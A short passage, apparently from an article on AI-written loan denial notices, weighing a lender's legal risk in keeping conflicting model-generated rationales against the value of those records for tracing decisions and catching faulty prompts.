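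Lenders may hesitate to keep nine rationales that conflict with the one they sent, since an applicant's lawyer could use them as evidence. But a lender that deletes them loses its best way to show that the notice came from the run that made the decision, or to find a faulty prompt before it produces thousands of inaccurate letters.
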